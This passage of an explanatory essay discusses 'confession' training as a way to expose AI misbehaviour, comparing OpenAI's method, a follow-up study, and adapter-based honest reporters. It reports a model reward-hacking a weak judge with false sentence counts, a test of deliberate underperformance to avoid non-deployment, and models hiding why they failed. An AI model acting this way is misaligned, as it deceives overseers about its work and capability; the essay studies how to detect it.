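OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the judge increasingly accepted the false counts. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training and eventually reported nearly all its failures. This is encouraging, though a miscounted sentence is unusually easy to prove once someone has pointed it out.

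The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the misbehavior had caused it to fail an objective. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, to see whether it would fail deliberately. In most of the missed cases, the trained model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say why.

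Confessions also work only for faults the model can recognise. According to OpenAI, nearly all failures to confess occurred when the model was confused or did not realise it had made a mistake. A chatbot that learned "1 April" from a misprint or an outdated announcement would not know it had an error to confess. If it guessed the date or lied on its operator's instructions, a confession could reveal that. A checker with an up-to-date source could catch all of these errors but not tell them apart, so the two methods would complement each other.

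Asking for a separate report may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a model that was prompted to produce a report together with its answer, with no training or reward for honesty, and found that the report mirrored the answer. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, since OpenAI's method relies on the separate reward and asks for the confession after the answer is finished.

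*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the honest report from the answer more than OpenAI's confession method does. It trains the reporter as an adapter, a set of extra parameters that is switched off while the main model writes its answer, so training the reporter cannot change the main model's answers. OpenAI's method uses the same parameters for both, so training on confessions could in principle affect the answers too.

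At the output layer, an operator could use a confession to warn the user that an answer was a guess. But developers would have to be careful about reusing confessions in later training. If they trained the next model only on answers whose confessions reported no fault, it would have no examples of admitting fault, and the incentive to conceal could return.
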